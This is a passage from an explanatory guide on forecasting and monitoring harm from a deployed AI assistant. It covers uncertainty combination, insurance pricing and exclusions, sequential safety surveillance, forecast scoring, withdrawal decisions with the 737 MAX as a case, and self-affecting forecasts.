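
Experts on severe AI harm have few past cases on which to test their judgement, and those who do well on test questions may not do well at predicting severe harm. The method used to combine their answers can also matter more than any single answer. If three experts put the chance of a $1 billion disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7%, or $37 million in expected harm, while the geometric mean is 1%, or $10 million.

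A scenario model breaks a disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose 190 million of the assistant's remaining conversations are agent tasks, and one in a million includes a command that could destroy a company's data. If safeguards miss 1% of these commands and backups fail in 10% of the remaining cases, the expected number of disasters is

190 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.19

At $50 million each, these disasters add $9.5 million to the expected harm. But the steps may not be independent. If the fault that defeats the safeguards often damages the backups too, backups might fail half the time, and the expected harm would rise to $47.5 million. The estimate also leaves out any disaster that nobody thought to include.

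Scenario models of cyberattacks have produced widely different loss estimates. Henderson and colleagues cite early studies that estimated losses of 0.2% to 2% of GDP. A later study applied one method to six extreme scenarios, and its estimates still ranged from $0.7 billion to $35 billion.

### What insurers are doing in 2026

Most insurers have covered AI losses implicitly, under policies they wrote for other risks. Trout and colleagues report that this "silent" cover accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI.

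Insurers are starting to exclude these losses. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026) describes three versions in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to coverage for products and completed work.

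US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues. Jergler reported in July that it could take some time to learn how widely insurers would use the standard exclusions. Marsh, a large insurance broker, opposes broad exclusions, and its chief executive said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

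Insurers have reason to worry about severity. Trout and colleagues describe a progression from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This progression is weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier, because the largest loss tends to rise as incidents accumulate even if the distribution stays the same. With a tail exponent of 1.2, ten times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about seven times as large.

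Some specialist insurers do sell AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, propose this pricing formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The system and sector factors adjust for safeguards and the type of business. The accumulation loading accounts for the possibility that one fault affects many customers. With a mean severity of $60,000, the assistant's remaining incidents would have an expected cost of $9.12 million. If the accumulation loading were 1.5, the profit margin were 20% and the other factors were 1, the premium would be $17.1 million.

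A policy limit lets an insurer set a price even when the expected harm is infinite. With a limit of $50 million per incident and a minimum loss of $10,000, the average insured loss would be about $51,000 at an exponent of 1.2 and $324,000 at 0.74. The premium isn't an estimate of total harm because it leaves out losses above the limit.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes with losses below about $50 billion and almost none above that. For larger losses, they suggest industry mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government support.

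## Combining the parts into one projection and checking it

So far, each alternative projection for the assistant has changed only one assumption. Several assumptions may be wrong at once, so an analyst needs a procedure that lets them all vary together.

### The full procedure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out such a procedure for deliberate misuse of AI. Analysts estimate the harm attackers would do without AI, choose indicators of a model's abilities, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how much those abilities would add to each part of the risk. A computer simulation then combines the answers. An analyst who starts from incidents can work in a similar order but take some of the numbers from the model's own record:

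| Step | What the analyst measures | What the analyst judges | Central case for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define harm and exposure | Nothing yet | What counts as an incident, and the unit of exposure | Harmful events; conversations |
| Correct the count | Known incidents and their reporting dates | The share still missing | 8, uncorrected |
| Estimate a rate for each use | Incidents and past exposure by use | How far to pool the uses | 0.08 per million overall |
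| Choose a trend | When each incident occurred | Whether the trend will continue | Constant rate |
| Project use | Past growth and usage mix | Future growth, mix and retirement date | 1,900 million more conversations, same mix |
| Add attack scenarios | Known attacks and past patching times | How often attacks will succeed, and for how long | None |
| Attach severity | Costs of known incidents | Costs of the worst future ones | $10,000 on average |
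| Simulate | Nothing new | How errors in the other steps are related | 152 incidents, $1.52 million |

The analyst should correct the record for reporting delay before fitting the Crow-AMSAA curve to it. If the analyst corrects the count but then applies a falling curve fitted to the uncorrected record, the projection will rely on a decline that the correction may have removed.

### Combining the uncertainties

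Mengesha and colleagues treat each uncertain quantity as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and their uncertainty factors mark its 95% range. Suppose the assistant's analyst chooses these factors:

| Source of uncertainty | Factor | Share of the combined variance (log scale) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current rate | 2 | 10% |
| Trend | 3 | 25% |
| Usage mix | 2.3 | 15% |
| Reporting | 2 | 10% |
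| Severity | 4 | 40% |

The factors are illustrative, but some match earlier results. The exact limits for eight incidents are roughly half and twice that count, and raising agent tasks to 40% of use multiplied the projection by 2.3.

If the five errors are independent, the combined factor U follows from

ln U = √[(ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 2.3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 4)²] ≈ 2.19

so U is about 9. The 95% range for the assistant's future harm runs from about $170,000 to $13.5 million. For the number of incidents alone, without severity, the factor is 5.4 and the range is 28 to 825.

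The distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median. If the median is $1.52 million, the mean is about $2.8 million. The harm has a 14% chance of exceeding $5 million and a 5% chance of exceeding $10 million.

Learning the current rate exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 8.9 to 8.0. Halving the severity factor, from 4 to 2, would reduce the combined factor to 6.2. So the developer would gain more from finding out how severe incidents are than from measuring the current rate more precisely. Other projections may differ. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that no single factor explains most of the uncertainty.

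Errors in different parts of the projection are often related. Unreported incidents may be milder than the known ones, so the more incidents go unreported, the lower the true average severity would be. A shift towards agent tasks could instead make incidents both more common and more severe.

| Assumption about the errors | Combined factor | 95% range for future harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| All independent | 8.9 | $170,000 to $13.5 million |
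| Reporting and severity have a correlation of −0.5 | 7.1 | $220,000 to $10.7 million |
| Usage mix and severity have a correlation of +0.5 | 11.4 | $130,000 to $17.4 million |
| Every pair has a correlation of +0.3 | 24 | $60,000 to $36 million |
| All move together | 110 | $14,000 to $168 million |

Multiplying all the upper limits together also gives the last row. That result is far too pessimistic if the errors are independent, but assuming independence is too optimistic if one mistaken belief affects several estimates. To account for this, the cyberattack study takes all the factors in each simulation run from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about both the number of attacks and their cost, the combined result reflects that.

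The formula is enough for five log-normal factors, but a simulation can also handle separate uses and heavy tails. In each run, the computer draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the expected number of incidents, draws the actual number from a Poisson distribution and assigns each incident a cost. After many thousands of runs, the analyst reads the range from the totals. The extra work is worthwhile for heavy tails because a tail exponent of 1.2 gives a mean loss of $60,000, which is six times the central estimate and outside the factor of four.

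### Showing attack scenarios separately

Suppose there is a 10% chance of the lasting tenfold rise considered earlier, which would lead to 836 further incidents instead of 152. The probability-weighted average is 220 further incidents, which is not the number projected in either case.

The 10% is also the least reliable number in the calculation. If the analyst reports 152 and 836 separately, readers can apply their own probability.

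Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, go further by separating cyberattacks by type of attacker, from unskilled criminals to states. For each type, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm the same attackers would do without AI. Separating the types is useful because a safeguard such as an identity check might stop one type of attacker and barely slow another, and this difference would be lost in a single average.

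### Updating and watching for a change

As incidents arrive, the analyst adds them and the new exposure to the record, revises the corrections for late reports and runs the simulation again. The analyst may also have to discard some old evidence. Pan and colleagues note that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data sources or its tools change.

The developer also needs to know quickly if the incident rate has risen. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for weekly checks, because every check is another chance for bad luck to look like a real increase. Vaccine safety researchers in the US use the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period to 5%. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the version for Poisson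 counts:

LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

Here c is the number of incidents since monitoring began and μ is the number expected at the normal rate. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better a raised rate explains the count than the normal rate does. It is zero if c is no higher than μ. An alarm occurs when the LLR reaches a critical value, which depends on the planned length of monitoring. For a period with 20 expected incidents, the critical value is 3.63, or 3.29 if the developer ignores any alarm before the third incident.

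At the assistant's normal rate, 20 incidents correspond to 250 million conversations. After 50 million, the developer expects four. Ten incidents would give

LLR = (4 − 10) + 10 ln(10/4) ≈ 3.16

which is just below 3.29. Eleven would give 4.13 and cause an alarm. A single test at the 5% level, without any allowance for repeated checks, would have caused one at nine.

Kulldorff and Silva's results also show how quickly the test would work for the assistant:

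| True rate compared with normal | Chance of an alarm within 250 million conversations | Average conversations before an alarm, if one occurs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 49% | 108 million |
| 2 times | 94% | 83 million |
| 3 times | Almost 100% | 32 million |

At 2.2 million conversations a day, the developer would typically detect a doubled rate after about 38 days. Waiting for at least three incidents slightly speeds up detection, because the test no longer has to guard against very early flukes and can use a lower critical value.

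*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the calculation assumes the normal rate is known without error, but eight incidents give only an estimate. A true rate of 0.12 per million, rather than 0.08, is well within the exact limits. If that had always been the assistant's rate, there would be a 49% chance of an alarm even though nothing had changed. The developer could avoid the problem by testing against the highest rate it is willing to accept instead of an estimated normal rate.

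Late reports also need an adjustment. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) multiplied the expected number of cases by the share that would have reached the database by each date. They applied MaxSPRT month by month to past records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. The test would have raised alarms for severe allergic reactions and heart inflammation before the regulator acted. It raised none for a bowel condition that the researchers included because they did not expect vaccines to cause it.

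An alarm is a reason to investigate, since better recording can raise the measured rate of harm even when the danger hasn't grown. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the US system in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the reverse of what earlier studies had found. The recorded seizure rate had been rising over time, probably because data collection had improved.

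### Scoring short forecasts

An analyst who forecasts one month ahead can check each forecast soon after the month ends, and has 12 to score after a year. A lifetime forecast can be scored only once, when the model is retired and the decision it informed no longer matters. By then, the developer has probably changed the model in ways the forecast didn't assume. Such changes affect short forecasts less. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites Covid-19 researchers who chose short horizons because unknown future health measures would barely affect the result.

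Back-testing lets the analyst score some forecasts without waiting for new data. The analyst hides the later part of the record, forecasts it from the earlier part and compares the forecast with what happened. The assistant had five incidents in its first 50 million conversations and three in the next 50 million. A constant rate would have predicted five for the second period, while a Crow-AMSAA curve fitted to the first five incidents would have predicted 3.3.

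The curve was closer, but this is weak evidence for it. With Poisson forecasts, the chance of exactly three incidents was 22% under the curve and 14% under the constant rate, a ratio of only 1.6. Even if the curve were right, it would take about ten such comparisons on average to favour it by 20 to 1.

The back-test has to use the record as it stood at the time. If the analyst includes first-period incidents that were reported later, the forecast uses information that nobody had then.

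To score a forecast fairly, the analyst also has to consider its stated uncertainty. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual count, and higher is better. *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020) defines the interval score as the width of the prediction interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 points for every incident by which the count misses the interval.

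Consider two forecasts for the assistant's next 100 million conversations. Both have an average of eight incidents, but one treats the rate as known and the other allows for uncertainty about it with a negative binomial distribution:

| | Rate treated as known | Rate uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% prediction interval | 3 to 14 | 2 to 17 |
| Log score if 8 incidents occur | −1.97 | −2.32 |
| Log score if 18 occur | −6.97 | −4.94 |
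| Interval score if 8 occur | 11 | 15 |
| Interval score if 18 occur | 171 | 55 |

The confident forecast scores slightly better when the count is typical and much worse otherwise. A third rule, the ranked probability score, compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this score stays finite even if a forecast gave the outcome zero probability, whereas the log score becomes infinitely bad. The log score therefore seems better suited to harm forecasts, where a confident underestimate is the worst mistake.

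A forecast's score means little without a benchmark to compare it with. OpenAI compared its deployment simulations with the previous model's rates, and the assistant's analyst could use a constant rate as the benchmark. But good scores on short forecasts don't validate a lifetime projection. The constant rate and the Crow-AMSAA curve differ by only three incidents over the next 100 million conversations, but by 92 over the rest of the assistant's life.

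### Deciding whether to withdraw the model

Suppose the developer has set a threshold of $5 million in future harm for withdrawing the assistant. The median of $1.52 million and the mean of $2.8 million are both below it. But there is a 14% chance that the harm will exceed $5 million, which is too high if the developer will accept no more than 10%. The developer therefore has to specify whether the threshold applies to the median, the mean or the probability of exceeding it. The cyberattack study suggests that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding an amount to an expected value.

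Anterola and colleagues compare expected harm with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. They calculate that for a model as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level with public access. This implies that public access would cause about $67 billion of additional harm a year. The $67 billion is proportional to their estimate of global cybercrime losses, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using the low end of that interval would still give about $13 billion.

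The comparison is still rough because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the researchers add up a year of attacks. They also chose most of the other inputs themselves, as illustrations.

A developer can also wait for more evidence, though harm may occur in the meantime. Suppose keeping the assistant in service is worth $3 million. There is an 80% chance that its remaining incidents will cost $1 million in total, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that would add an average of nine severe incidents, at $1 million each, over the remaining conversations. The assistant has had no severe incidents so far, but even with the fault, there would have been a 62% chance of that.

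| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---:|
| Withdraw now | $0 |
| Keep the assistant whatever happens | $0.2 million |
| Review after 100 million more conversations and withdraw if a severe incident has occurred | $0.7 million |
| Withdraw as soon as a severe incident occurs | $1.4 million |

Waiting makes sense here because a severe incident costs less than the assistant is worth and the developer hears about it immediately. If one severe incident could cost $1 billion, the developer could not afford to wait for one and learn from it.

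The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced a much more serious version of this choice after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA projected that without a fix to the flight control software, the fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year lifetime, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths.

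The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019, another crash killed 157 people, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports.

The projected total of 15.4 crashes was alarming, but the same figures implied a small risk in the short term. Only 387 of the aircraft were in service by March. If the projected crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, the chance of a crash among those in service in the seven months before the fix would have been about 2%. The March crash suggests that the projection was far too low. It relied on a judgement that 99 of 100 pilots would respond correctly to the fault, although one of Boeing's own test pilots had failed to respond in time in a simulator. That judgement was too uncertain to support a total given to one decimal place.

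The decision also depends on what people would use instead. Mengesha and colleagues recommend considering net harm, which subtracts any harm that the AI system prevents by replacing something else. Suppose the assistant's users would switch to an older model with 0.12 incidents per million conversations. If they had all 1,900 million conversations with it, there would be 228 incidents, so withdrawing the assistant would lead to 76 more incidents than keeping it. If they had only half as many conversations, there would be 114 incidents, 38 fewer than if the assistant stayed. An insurer still needs the gross figure of 152, because it pays for the assistant's incidents regardless of how many the older model would have caused.

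### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX until Boeing had changed it, so nobody can know whether an unmodified fleet would have had 15 more crashes. A forecast about an AI model has the same problem if the developer acts on it. If the developer adds a filter because of a forecast of 152 incidents, and only 40 occur, the forecast may still have been right about the assistant without the filter.

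As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Later economists replied that a forecast can sometimes allow for its own effect. For example, if every two incidents in the assistant's forecast prompt enough safety work to prevent one, a forecast of F would lead to 152 − F/2 incidents, and a forecast of about 101 would come true.

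That solution doesn't always exist. Suppose the developer adds the filter only if the forecast is above 100. A forecast of 152 leads to 40 incidents and a forecast of 40 leads to 152, so neither comes true. Even when a self-consistent number exists, it doesn't much help a developer decide how much safety work to do, because calculating it requires assuming that decision.

Boeken and colleagues recommend making a separate forecast for each action, which here means 152 incidents without the filter and 40 with it. Both forecasts can be correct whatever the developer decides, as long as they affect the outcome only through that decision. If publishing them also made users more cautious, the number of incidents with or without the filter would still depend on the forecasts.

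However, only one of the two can be compared with actual events. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe the same difficulty in hospitals. An algorithm predicts which patients will soon need to return, and doctors arrange follow-up appointments for those at high risk. If the appointments work, fewer of these patients return, and the algorithm appears to have overestimated their risk. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, conclude that without data from an actual intervention, evaluations of such models need strong assumptions, give only best-case limits or fail to measure anything meaningful.

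The assistant's developer could create such data by giving the filter to a random half of users at first. Over 100 million conversations, the other half would have about four incidents, which is too few to measure anything but a very large effect. The developer would also be knowingly leaving those users unprotected. It could instead give everyone the filter and replay a sample of their conversations through the unfiltered assistant, without showing anyone the answers. At the earlier rate of 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations, a million replays would produce about 100. This would test the forecast's estimate of harmful outputs, but not its estimate of how many would have led to incidents. The developer can still score the forecasts of total use and usage mix if the filter doesn't change how people use the assistant.
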